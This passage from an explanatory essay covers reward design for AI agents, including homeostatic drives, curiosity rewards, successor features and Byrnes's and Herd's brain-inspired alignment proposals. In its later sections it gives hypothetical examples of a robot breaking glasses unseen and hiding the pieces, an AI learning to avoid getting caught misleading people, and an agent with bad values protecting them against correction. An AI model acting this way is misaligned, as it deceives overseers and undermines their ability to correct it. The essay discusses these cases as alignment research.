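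The experiment also suggests which things to build into the reward and which to leave for the agent to learn as values. Water was necessary in every environment, so it belonged in the reward, but its location varied, so each agent had to learn where to find it through its action values.

In another experiment, food was inside boxes that the agent had to open. The boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still made opening a box more rewarding than leaving it closed. Agents with this reward practised on empty boxes and began eating as soon as the food appeared, whereas agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn to open boxes. Someone watching the first half would probably have called the successful agents playful or curious.

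Finding these rewards took thousands of simulated lifetimes and a measure of success that a program could calculate. Sorg and colleagues proposed adjusting the reward during a single lifetime instead, which requires fewer simulated lifetimes but still requires such a measure.

### Hunger as distance from a set point

The thirst penalty was either on or off, while real needs grow gradually. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the body's condition. Each variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive, D, is the distance from the set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

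r = D(before) − D(after)

If the robot's only need is its battery, its drive could be

D = ((100 − battery)/100)²

where the battery's charge is a percentage. Charging from 40 to 60 percent reduces the drive from 0.36 to 0.16 and earns 0.20. Charging from 80 to 100 percent reduces it from 0.04 to 0 and earns only 0.04. The same amount of charge is worth five times as much to the emptier robot. A fixed reward for each visit to the charger would not have this effect. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning* describes (in its 2024 discussion of related work) an experiment by Yoshida and colleagues in which a simple reward for capturing food failed to produce homeostatic behavior, meaning behavior that keeps the body near its set points.

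Keramati and Gutkin's general formula lets one need weaken another:

D = (Σ |set point − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Suppose the robot also has to keep its motor at a safe temperature. Let x be the battery's shortfall and y the motor's distance from its ideal temperature, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is √(x⁴ + y⁴). If the motor is at its ideal temperature (y = 0), charging from 40 to 60 percent gives a reward of 0.20, as before. If y is 0.8, the same charge gives only about 0.07. Animals show similar effects, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behavior.

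Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it discounts the future. Adding up the rewards step by step shows why:

return = D₀ − (1 − γ) · (D₁ + γ·D₂ + γ²·D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can raise the return only by keeping later drives low. Without discounting, gains and losses cancel, and the return depends only on the first and last drives. A robot that goes from 40 to 60 percent charge therefore earns 0.20, whether it charges directly or first drains its battery to 10 percent. With a discount factor of 0.9, draining first earns −0.45 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.135, so charging directly is better.

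Under this formula, a fully charged robot starts with a drive of 0, so its return can never be positive. Its best possible return is 0, which it can get by staying on the charger forever or by switching itself off. The Crafter agent that walked into lava had a similar incentive. Like that agent, a homeostatic agent needs a penalty for dying. It also needs some other reward for leaving the charger.

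In simulations, Keramati and Gutkin's agents learned to act before a need arose. A cue signalled a drop in body temperature an hour ahead, and the agents learned to warm themselves when it appeared. They also learned to avoid extreme conditions without experiencing them. An agent that started 30 units from its set point never moved more than 40 units away in a million steps. However, each action changed its condition by only one unit, so it had many chances to turn back. A robot next to a staircase may not have those chances, because a single step could make it fall.

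An animal also has to estimate how much an outcome will reduce its drive, because digestion takes time. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it relies on taste and smell. This would explain why thirsty animals in an older experiment learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes nutritious but contains no calories. The robot would have the same weakness if it calculated its reward from a sensor that detects contact with the charger, whether or not any current flows.

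### Curiosity and the television problem

Hunger and thirst can't make an agent explore once its needs are met. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to add curiosity by rewarding an agent for observations that its world model fails to predict:

r = (what the agent observed − what it predicted)²

A robot with this reward would open an unfamiliar door because it can't predict what is behind it. After several visits, its predictions improve, the reward shrinks, and the robot moves on. This kind of curiosity has no set point, but it varies with the agent's condition, as a drive should, because it depends on what the agent has already learned.

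The method fails when something stays unpredictable no matter how much the agent learns. Suppose the robot finds a machine that flips a fair coin, and the robot records heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is always 0.5, so it earns a reward of 0.25 on every flip. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem by placing a television in a simulated maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel at random. The television greatly slowed the agents' progress towards the goal, though some reached it reliably after much longer training.

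Rewarding the agent for how much it learns, instead of for how wrong its predictions are, avoids this problem. Suppose the robot estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). The first head moves its estimate from 0.50 to 0.67. After 50 heads in 100 flips, another head moves it only from 0.500 to 0.505. The prediction error is as large as it was on the first flip, but the robot has almost nothing left to learn from the coin, so a reward for information gained fades to zero. However, measuring how much a large neural network has learned from one observation takes a lot of computing, and the result is only approximate.

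Burda and colleagues used a method that needed less computation later in 2018. A fixed network with random weights turned each image into a set of numbers, and another network learned to predict those numbers. Because the same image always produces the same numbers, the prediction error mostly measures how unfamiliar the image is. With this error added to the game's points as a reward, their agent became the first to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with few rewards, without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The agent also developed an unplanned habit of jumping back and forth over moving skulls after it had collected the points it could reach, probably because dangerous moments were rare in its experience and therefore stayed unfamiliar.

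### LeCun's fixed costs and trainable critic

LeCun combined several of these ideas in a 2022 proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His agent minimises a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The total cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) is a weighted sum of terms for things like pain, hunger and curiosity. Designers write these terms, and learning can't change them. The trainable critic (TC) predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent stores past states in a memory with the intrinsic costs that followed, and the critic learns to predict those costs from the states. A planner then uses the world model to look for a sequence of actions with a low total cost.

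Suppose the robot considers two plans that both leave its battery at 30 percent, one ending next to the charger and the other upstairs. With the squared drive as the intrinsic cost, both end at 0.49. If the critic forecasts a later cost of 0.1 by the charger and 0.8 upstairs, the totals are 0.59 and 1.29, so the planner chooses to finish near the charger. The robot can learn new ways to avoid running out of charge, but it can't learn to ignore its battery unless the critic's forecasts are badly wrong. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a guide to AI safety, gives the brain's innate reward circuits a role similar to that of the intrinsic cost.

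Engineers have since built the planner and world model and, in separate work, a critic that helps a planner look further ahead, but these systems have simpler motives. In 2025, researchers at Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained mainly on internet video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could control a robot arm in laboratories it had never seen. A person supplied a picture of the desired result, and the planner searched for movements whose predicted outcome resembled it. The arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in roughly 65 to 80 percent of attempts. The system's only objective was to match the picture, so it had no drives that lasted beyond the task.

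TD-MPC2, which researchers at the University of California San Diego introduced in 2023, comes closer to the combination of cost and critic. It plans a few steps ahead with a learned world model, adds up the predicted rewards and uses a critic to estimate the rewards after that. It worked on 104 simulated control tasks with the same settings. But each task had its own reward, so these results don't show how an agent with a permanent set of competing drives would behave.

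### Why one critic adapts slowly

A critic can respond to changing needs, as the Crafter critic did with thirst, if its input includes them and its training covered the relevant range. It responds less well when the importance of a need changes in a way that did not occur in training.

Suppose the robot has no world model and has learned only the totals from its first scoring: 0.5 for carrying the glass quickly, 5.6 for carrying it slowly and 3.0 for charging. Its owner then raises the weight given to the battery from 5 to 20. The correct totals are now −1.0, 2.6 and 12.0, but the robot still acts on the old ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, each slow delivery moves its estimate for that action a tenth of the remaining way to 2.6. If the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate, it would need 20 more slow deliveries before it tried the charger. Each delivery uses a fifth of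 the battery, so the battery would be empty after five at most.

The totals contain predictions that are still correct, but the robot can't separate them from the old weights. An animal can adjust its behavior faster than this. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory with an account of how the brain adjusts learned values to the body's current state.

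### Storing predictions separately from weights

André Barreto and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a solution in 2017, building on a 1993 idea of Peter Dayan's. The network predicts features, which are measurable aspects of the outcome, instead of reward. The agent multiplies each predicted feature by its current weight and adds up the results. For the robot, the weights are 10 for a quick delivery, 8 for a slow delivery, −20 for a breakage and either 5 or 20 for the change in charge.

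| Candidate action | Quick delivery | Slow delivery | Breakage | Change in charge | Score at weight 5 | Score at weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry quickly | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Carry slowly | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Charge | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | 3.0 | 12.0 |

The robot goes to the charger as soon as the weight changes, and its predictions don't need retraining. A homeostatic drive could set the weight automatically. Under the squared drive, one percentage point of charge is worth about four times as much at 20 percent battery as at 80 percent.

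The table covers only one step. Successor features, which give the method its name, are the discounted sums of each feature over the future:

ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ₁ + γ·φ₂ + γ²·φ₃ + …

Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

Here φ (phi) is the list of features at each step, ψ (psi) is the list of their sums and w is the list of weights. With a discount of 0.9, the total for the change in charge is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.34 if the robot carries the glass slowly and then charges, and 0.42 if it charges first. Delivering first still scores slightly higher at a battery weight of 5, but at a weight of 20, charging first scores higher, with 14.34 against 13.4.

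These sums depend on what the robot does after its first action. The figure of 0.34 is for a robot that charges after the delivery. If its policy during training was to carry a second glass instead, the stored total for charge is −0.38. Delivering would then score about 4.9 at the new weight, although the robot would get 13.4 if it charged next. Changing the weights updates the scores at once, but the predictions are still for the old policy.

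Barreto and colleagues reduced this problem by storing successor features for several policies. The agent scores every action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest score. They proved that, if the predictions are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy under the new weights. It may still be far from the best policy, especially if none of the stored ones suits the new situation. In their simulated navigation tasks, where the rewards for collecting objects kept changing, the method adapted much faster than ordinary Q-learning.

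The designer also has to provide the right features. If the owner wants the robot to be quiet and no feature measures noise, no choice of weights will make it quiet. A network can learn features from data, but then it may be unclear which weight to raise.

### One total or several competing values

Successor features track the outcomes separately but still add them into one score. Another design gives each drive its own value network, which learns only from that drive's reward, and combines the networks' scores when the agent acts.

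*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023) compared agents that learned from a single combined measure of success with agents that had a separate module for each need. All of them had to keep several simulated bodily variables near their set points. The modular agents coped better when the environment changed and when the number of needs grew. They also explored without the designers adding random actions, probably because a change in the most urgent need can send an agent somewhere it would not otherwise have gone. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of this research, describes the modules as learning independently and competing when the agent selects an action.

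A similar argument applies to agents that face a series of different tasks. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) explains that an agent can keep several value functions and activate or weight them selectively, so that it learns new things without forgetting what it knew. This supports having more than one value function, though the functions in that paper don't represent different bodily needs.

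If the agent follows only the module with the strongest preference, it can miss a good compromise. Suppose the robot can take the direct route to the living room, take a route that passes a charger, or go only to the main charger. The delivery module scores these options 10, 8 and 0, and the battery module scores them 0, 8 and 10. If the robot adds the scores, it chooses the route past the charger, which totals 16. If it follows either module alone, it chooses an option that totals 10.

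But adding the scores can fail if each module learned its scores as if it would control the robot from then on. Suppose the robot can deliver or charge, and the run ends after either. The delivery module scores delivering 10 and charging 0, and the battery module does the opposite. The robot can also wait for a step. The delivery module scores waiting 0.9 × 10 = 9, because a delivery would follow if that module were in control. The battery module also scores waiting 9, because charging would follow if it were in control. Waiting therefore gets a total of 18, compared with 10 for delivering or charging, so the robot waits forever.

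Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars described a remedy in 2003. Each module learns the value of the policy that the whole agent follows, rather than the policy that would be best for that module alone. If the robot keeps waiting, both modules learn that waiting brings no reward, the score for waiting falls below 10, and the robot acts. The sum of the modules' values then equals the value a single critic would learn from the combined reward, and each drive's contribution is still available to the agent.

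Separate values have a practical advantage even when the agent adds them together. Burda's agent for Montezuma's Revenge forecast game points and unfamiliarity separately, which let it use a longer time horizon for the points. A 2017 system from Microsoft's Maluuba laboratory learned a separate value for each pellet, ghost and fruit in Ms. Pac-Man and reached the game's maximum score of 999,990, although its designers had told it which objects to track.

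Combining rewards too early can also lose information when there is no critic. GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task, divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, a language-model agent might earn 1 point for a correct result and 1 for staying within its budget. If one of two attempts earns nothing, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether the other attempt earns one point or both, so satisfying two aims counts no more than satisfying one. In January 2026, researchers at Nvidia proposed standardising each reward separately before adding them, which gives the attempt that earned both points an advantage of +2. They reported better results than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming.

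None of these methods determines how much each drive should count. If an engineer records the battery's charge in percentage points instead of fractions and leaves the weight at 5, the charger's score rises from 3 to 300, and the robot stops delivering glasses. Competition between modules has the same problem, because the agent has to compare how strong the modules' preferences are. In the experiments with homeostatic agents, the researchers chose the set points and the scales, and they could measure how well the agents met all their needs. A household robot's designers would have to decide how to weigh a full battery against broken glasses.

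## Would copying the brain's arrangement give an AI the values its designers want?

Most people can weigh their wish to eat against their wish not to break a glass, although nobody gave them numerical values for either. They also come to want things that genes could not specify, such as getting out of debt. Some researchers therefore propose building AI agents that are organized like the brain. Steven Byrnes has worked out a detailed plan of this kind, in which he divides the brain into a small part that issues rewards and a large part that learns from them.

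### Byrnes's two subsystems

*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series of posts Byrnes last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can act competently in any domain.) The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Byrnes claims that it learns from scratch, meaning its output is useless early in life and improves only with experience. The steering subsystem, which consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It contains rules such as "get goosebumps when cold" and "find food more rewarding when undernourished". On Byrnes's account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status largely because their steering subsystems reward different things.

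The steering subsystem can't directly use what the learning subsystem has learned. The genome can't specify which neurons will come to represent debt or soy sauce, so no innate rule can refer to those neurons. For the same reason, the steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey. It detects the shape with an innate circuit in the brainstem instead of the visual cortex.

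Byrnes describes a decision as a cycle with four steps:

1. The thought generator, roughly the cortex, produces a thought, such as a memory or a plan to stand up. It does the work of both a policy and a world model.
2. Perhaps hundreds or thousands of predictors, which he calls thought assessors, score the thought. One of them works like a critic and estimates how good the thought is overall. Others forecast particular reactions, such as tasting something sweet or crying.
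3. The steering subsystem combines these scores with information about the body, such as pain or hunger, and gives the thought a final score, its valence.
4. A thought with positive valence persists and can control the muscles. A thought with negative valence gives way to another one.

Byrnes's version resembles LeCun's design, but it predicts many quantities besides reward, and its innate part can override the critic's estimate. It also compares many options one after another. For example, someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café, and keeps whichever thought has the higher valence.

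Copying this arrangement wouldn't give an AI human values, and Byrnes doesn't claim it would. He expects a general AI to need a few innate drives, such as curiosity early in its training. But guilt, loyalty and a sense of fairness depend on other innate circuits, and some people who seem to lack those circuits are highly capable. A developer could leave them out, reward the system for increasing a company's bank balance, and still get a competent agent. Byrnes argues that an AI would have human social drives only if researchers worked out how these drives work and convinced developers to include them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says that finding code that would produce good social motives is an unsolved problem.

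Byrnes's argument is about future AI systems with this design, which he contrasts with language models in *Foom & Doom 2*. He thinks a language model produces a skilful output almost entirely because a person would have produced it in similar circumstances.

### From a first bite to a plan

Byrnes's main example is a person who tries prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, and comes to want another slice. Before the first bite, the person may believe that the cake will be good, but the thought assessors forecast only a mild reaction. Then the taste reaches the brainstem, where innate circuits respond with salivation, hormones and a high valence. Because this response is stronger than the forecast, the steering subsystem sends corrections to the assessors. They learn to connect the response with whatever the cortex was representing at the time, including the concept of eating this cake. The innate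 reaction to the taste has thus made the person want prinsesstårta, which no innate circuit can recognise.

Two years later, the person thinks of the cake. Suppose an idle thought leads to a plan half the time, a plan leads to a phone order to the bakery half the time, and an order always leads to a slice worth 10. Without discounting, temporal-difference learning gives the order a value of 10, the plan 5 and the idle thought 2.5. Each step towards the cake has a higher valence than the one before, so the plan replaces the idle thought, and the order replaces the plan.

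Byrnes thinks the assessors learn this pattern early in life for thoughts in general. Once the cake seems good, the thoughts that lead to it seem good too. He admits he has no rigorous model of this step and doesn't know what distinguishes a definite plan from an idle thought in the cortex.

A person's current physical state can still interfere with a decision about the future. If they feel sick while ordering a cake for next week, the order feels unpleasant, even though they know the nausea will have passed by then. This is because one assessor predicts eating, and the steering subsystem lowers the valence in response to the nausea. The person may still order the cake if the critic's estimate is high enough, or if they think of something else with a positive valence, such as being a person who plans ahead.

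### Herd's proposal to edit the critic

Seth Herd, a neuroscientist who works on AI safety, claims that human preferences are largely the outputs of a critic, which learns to forecast reward even for concepts as abstract as freedom. The critic would also score subgoals, such as writing one function of a computer program. A person could then choose a subgoal without working out how it will lead to a meal or a salary, much as a chess player judges a position without playing out the game.

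If an AI worked this way, designers could inspect and change its values in one place. They would wait until the system had learned the relevant concepts but was still under their control, then prompt it to think about, say, helping people get what they want. While it did so, they would strengthen the connections to the critic from every active internal feature.

Suppose the household robot's critic scores a thought by multiplying each feature's activity by a weight and adding up the results. When the robot thinks of a person in the living room enjoying a drink, the features for comfort, living room and glass have activities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The designers add ten times each activity to that feature's weight, which raises the thought's score by 10 × (0.9² + 0.6² + 0.4²) = 13.3. But the score for the thought of a glass in an empty living room, with activities of 0, 1 and 1, also rises by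 10. To make the robot care about the person, the designers would also have to test many similar thoughts and lower the scores of the wrong ones.

Herd acknowledges that designers would still have to find the right internal features, decide what they want the AI to value, and prevent those values from shifting later. The critic may also hold only part of a person's preferences. An aversion to heroin, for example, may be stored partly in the policy.

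### What dopamine shows

Dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release, provides the best evidence that brains contain something like a critic. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first, the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once a light had regularly come before the juice, they fired when the light came on instead. If the juice then failed to come, their activity briefly dropped below its usual level.

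A temporal-difference error behaves this way. If the juice is worth 1, the light raises the forecast from 0 to 1, which is an error of +1. Juice that arrives as expected gives an error of 1 − 1 = 0, and missing juice gives 0 − 1 = −1. If a reward follows the light only half the time, the error should be about 0.5 at the light and another 0.5 if the reward comes. Animals' dopamine responses roughly fit those proportions.

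Dopamine also seems to cause learning. Rats that already expect sugar water after a sound usually learn little about a light later added to the sound, because the reward doesn't surprise them. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated the rats' dopamine neurons when the sugar water arrived, and the rats learned about the light.

Dopamine signals don't match the formula perfectly. Some dopamine neurons fire in response to punishment. The signal also depends on recent experience, so four food pellets produce a large response in an animal that has never received more, but a much smaller one in an animal that recently received ten. Herd infers that people don't maximise any single fixed quantity. Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different parts of a learning centre, according to an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. That fits Byrnes's many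 assessors better than it fits a single critic.

Some neuroscientists reject the idea that dopamine mainly serves learning. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed the evidence and studied animals whose dopamine had been depleted. They concluded that dopamine makes rewards and the cues for them attractive, so that the animal wants them, but is not responsible for the pleasure of a reward or for learning about it. Steinberg's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that dopamine has no part in learning, but dopamine could contribute to both learning and wanting.

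The evidence for abstract values is much thinner. A 2009 experiment found that monkeys' dopamine neurons respond to advance information about a drink, even when the information can't change how much they get. In people, brain scans show similar activity for money and for social approval, but the scans measure blood oxygen, not dopamine. The closest case to a learned standard comes from songbirds. As the *Asterisk* essay explains, a young bird memorises an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to how closely each note it sings matches the memory. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. The reward there depends on something the bird has learned, but only on song, which evolution prepared it to learn. No experiment has shown that a person's concept of freedom gets its importance from a forecast of reward.

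### The salt experiment

If a brain stored only the value of each cue, it would have to experience an outcome again before it could react to a change in the body's needs. Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this with salt in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who co-wrote the 1998 review.) They gave rats a solution about three times as salty as seawater through tubes placed in the rats' mouths. Just before each dose, a metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third lever signalled nothing.

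After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then gave them injections that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a condition these rats had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats approached it the first time they saw it and were sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their reactions to the other two levers didn't change, so the injections hadn't made all levers more attractive.

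A critic that stores only the lever's value couldn't have done this, because the rats hadn't yet tasted the salt in their new condition. When the salt followed the lever later that day, the lever didn't attract them more strongly than before. Several days later, after their salt levels had recovered, the lever attracted them much less, even though they hadn't tasted the strong salt solution again.

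Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates how attractive a cue is each time the animal meets it, by combining what the cue predicts with the body's current condition. The experiment is the reverse of outcome devaluation, in which a rat stops working for food that has become repulsive. It doesn't show that the rats imagined the salt and thought about how it would taste, because a system that stores predicted features and multiplies them by current needs, as successor features do, would behave the same way. So would Byrnes's model, in which the critic predicts something bad, another assessor predicts the taste of salt, and the steering subsystem overrides the critic because the body needs salt.

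In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes (2024) compares this with earlier research that seems to contradict it. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry. When the rats were full, they kept pressing about as much as before, unless they had previously eaten that food while full. They seemed to need to try the food in their new state before changing their behavior, whereas the salt-deprived rats did not.

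Byrnes thinks that forecasts of specific sensations, such as the taste of salt, become active only a few seconds ahead, and that rodents rely on the critic's stored estimate for anything further off. This would explain why the rats changed their minds about a lever that came just before the salt. The results in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* may be harder to explain this way. Rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another on alternate days. Later, with no liquid in either, salt-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. Reversing which rats were deprived reversed their preferences. The rats were choosing where to spend time rather than reacting to a signal that salt was about to arrive, though they may have expected a drink as soon as they entered.

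The salt experiment is a reason to design an AI with changing needs so that it predicts outcomes separately from judging how much they are currently worth. But animals seem to have an innate circuit for salt, and the experiment doesn't show that values such as honesty could change as quickly or in the same way.

### Emotions as value functions

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published in November 2025, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. When Patel asked what the machine learning equivalent of emotions would be, Sutskever said that it should be "some kind of a value function thing".

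He didn't press the comparison very far, saying there was no great equivalent because value functions didn't play a prominent part in AI at the time. His more careful claim was that emotions adjust the human value function in ways that evolution has fixed. He argued that because emotions are fairly simple, they remain useful in a world very unlike the one in which they evolved. But he said their usefulness has limits, since hunger, for example, guides people badly when food is plentiful. He also thought that anything an AI can do with a value function, it can do without one, only more slowly.

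*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) disputes both the example of the injured man and the conclusion drawn from it. The man may not have lost all emotion, and the injury may have damaged his thinking directly. Thoughts and emotions are also hard to separate, since an intuition that a claim is false could count as either. The post rejects the idea that emotions are simple, noting that many people can't explain the difference between shame and guilt.

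The case resembles that of Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who made ruinous decisions after a brain tumour damaged his frontal lobes. If Sutskever had Elliot in mind, the damage was in the cortex, which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. The damage could have impaired Elliot's ability to compare options while leaving his innate reactions intact. The case therefore supports the view that people need some way to evaluate options, but it doesn't show that emotions provide it.

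The comparison also does not settle which part of an agent corresponds to an emotion. Fear of a future loss resembles a critic's forecast, while the pain of a burn is closer to a reward. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, hunger changes how much reward an outcome brings. Patel was unsure whether to call the brainstem's contribution a value function or a reward function. When someone builds an agent, this choice determines whether learning can alter the emotion.

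### How can a simple circuit refer to a learned concept?

Sutskever can easily see how evolution could make people like a certain smell, because genes can connect a smell sensor to dopamine neurons. But people also care about their standing with others, and no sensor detects that. He considered whether the genome might reward activity at a fixed location in the cortex, but rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain to surgery still develop the usual regions in the remaining half.

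In Byrnes's model, a person can come to feel warmth at the thought of their sister without the genome specifying which neurons represent her. Suppose an innate circuit produces a feeling of warmth when it detects a human face. A thought assessor learns to forecast this feeling from thousands of signals in the cortex. It strengthens its connections to the signals that help, which may include those from neurons that have come to represent the sister. Eventually, the thought of her can activate the assessor on its own. If the steering subsystem accepts the forecast, the person feels warmth even when she is far away.

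The *Asterisk* essay explains laughter in the same way. Babies laugh when they detect a little danger while otherwise safe, as when someone tickles them. An assessor that learns to forecast laughter could extend the reaction to jokes and awkward moments at work. The essay also cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the steering subsystem contains many specialised rules. This is only indirect evidence, and nobody has yet confirmed that thought assessors exist in the form Byrnes describes. The essay estimates that testing the theory would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

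Even if the theory is right, the AI would learn to value only the concepts that happen to accompany the signal its designers start with. If they gave the household robot a circuit that detects smiles, the assessor would learn to value whatever comes before smiles, including a well-timed drink, a joke and a comforting lie. Human flourishing has no sensory cue, such as a face or a smell, from which the learning could start.

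Herd suggests instead letting the AI learn the concept first and connecting it to the critic afterwards. Byrnes proposed a similar plan in 2023 but has since become more pessimistic about it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he argues that people find "human flourishing" easy to apply because it is largely a synonym for "good". When they consider a strange new case, they look at it from several angles and notice how they feel. An AI without those innate reactions would have only its learned associations, and these can conflict. For example, persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up the faith might count as helping or as manipulation.

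A commenter on Byrnes's post disputes this, arguing that people learn much of their morality from culture, not instinct, and that models such as Claude already reason about unfamiliar cases with moral intuitions from their training. Byrnes anticipates part of this reply in his post. He says the science-fiction cases that people use to test language models aren't truly new, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Good answers in such tests show that a model has learned the concept in some detail, but not that the concept would remain reliable if an agent used it to choose among actions that nobody has written about.

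### When to stop updating the critic

Further learning will change any values that designers put into a critic. Suppose the robot has learned to score a broken glass as −20, because people scold it when they see one. It then starts breaking glasses unseen and hiding the pieces, which brings a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each hidden breakage moves the score for breaking a glass unseen a tenth of the way towards 0. After 20 of them, the score is about −2.4. The critic now predicts the reward more accurately, but it does less to deter the robot from breaking glasses, which is the opposite of what the designers wanted.

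Byrnes thinks the critic's updates generally make the agent's desires match the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. The obvious remedy is to stop the updates at some point by setting the critic's learning rate to zero. The world model could keep learning, so the robot could still find out where a new owner keeps the glasses. Byrnes thinks this would make the agent somewhat less capable, but perhaps not by much if it relies mainly on planning.

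Stopping early has its own risks. If someone happened to scold the robot at the piano on its first day, it might keep disliking the piano. Its final values would depend on the order of its experiences, which makes them hard to predict. Stopping early also wouldn't help if the critic were wrong from the beginning. For example, Byrnes expects an AI to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people visibly react when they catch it.

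Designers could also block only some updates. For example, they could insert a strong desire for human flourishing by hand, then let the other desires change but limit their strength so that none could compete with it. An agent might also protect its own values, as Byrnes does when he avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Whether that is good depends on the values the agent starts with, because an agent with bad values would have the same reason to avoid correction.

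Byrnes thinks that human compassion works partly by selective updating. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would find out. He would refuse, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. He thinks the brain updates its model of other people's feelings mainly when they are physically present, but keeps using it when they are absent. Getting away with a hidden harm therefore doesn't teach most people that the harm is unimportant. If the robot updated its score for breakages only when a person was watching, the score would stay at −20.

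Selective updating can also preserve mistakes. Someone with a strong fear of spiders may see thousands of harmless ones without becoming less afraid. The forecast of danger causes the fear, and the fear then seems to confirm the forecast. Selective updating also doesn't guarantee compassion in the first place. According to the comment on Byrnes's post, almost nobody objected to slavery for most of history, including people who saw slaves suffer every day.

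Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution. An agent could update too much in some ways and too little in others, so there may be no right amount in between. For example, the robot could learn to exploit one error in its reward while keeping a crude version of everything else.

### Why doesn't the agent just daydream?

If the critic gives a high score to thoughts of freedom or cake, an agent could satisfy itself by imagining success. Herd recognises this as the obvious objection to his theory. He answers that real rewards limit how far imagination can replace success. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat will be very hungry by evening, and the critic will learn that the daydream produced no food.

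This works only if the critic's output remains a forecast that real rewards can correct. In the cake example, the idle thought has a value of 2.5. Suppose the person goes on daydreaming and no reward arrives. With a discount of 0.9, the next forecast is worth 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, so the error is −0.25, and a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the value to 2.475. After 100 such steps, the value is about 0.9. But if half of the critic's score also counts as a reward, the target is 1.25 + 2.25 = 3.5, which is higher than the original forecast. The value then rises with every step and is above 120 after 100 steps.

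In people, a thought alone can bring real pleasure or distress. Byrnes's account of compassion depends on this, since the aliens' suffering affects him only through his thoughts. A designer who wanted an AI to have that kind of compassion would have to let some thoughts produce rewards while preventing pleasant fantasies from doing the same.

Herd and Byrnes both think a critic could learn to tell fantasies from plans. People can usually tell whether they are fantasizing or planning, so the brain must contain some signal that separates the two. Byrnes adds that fantasies should keep a little value because they sometimes lead to plans, as the idle thought of the cake did. Herd points out that rodents can learn that one light cancels the reward another light usually predicts. But judging whether an abstract thought is a serious plan is much harder, and neither Herd nor Byrnes has identified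 the signal.

The correction may also depend on having a body. A hungry person has to stop daydreaming within hours, whereas an AI with a permanent power supply and no similar needs could continue much longer. Its designers would have to provide some other regular reward that it couldn't get by imagining it.

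## Do the learned values sit in the value network, in the policy, or in both?

Herd's plan for editing an AI's values depends on the critic holding those values. But the agent's policy may have learned preferences of its own during training. AI safety researchers disagree about which part matters more, and therefore about which part engineers would have to inspect or change.

### Two views of the policy

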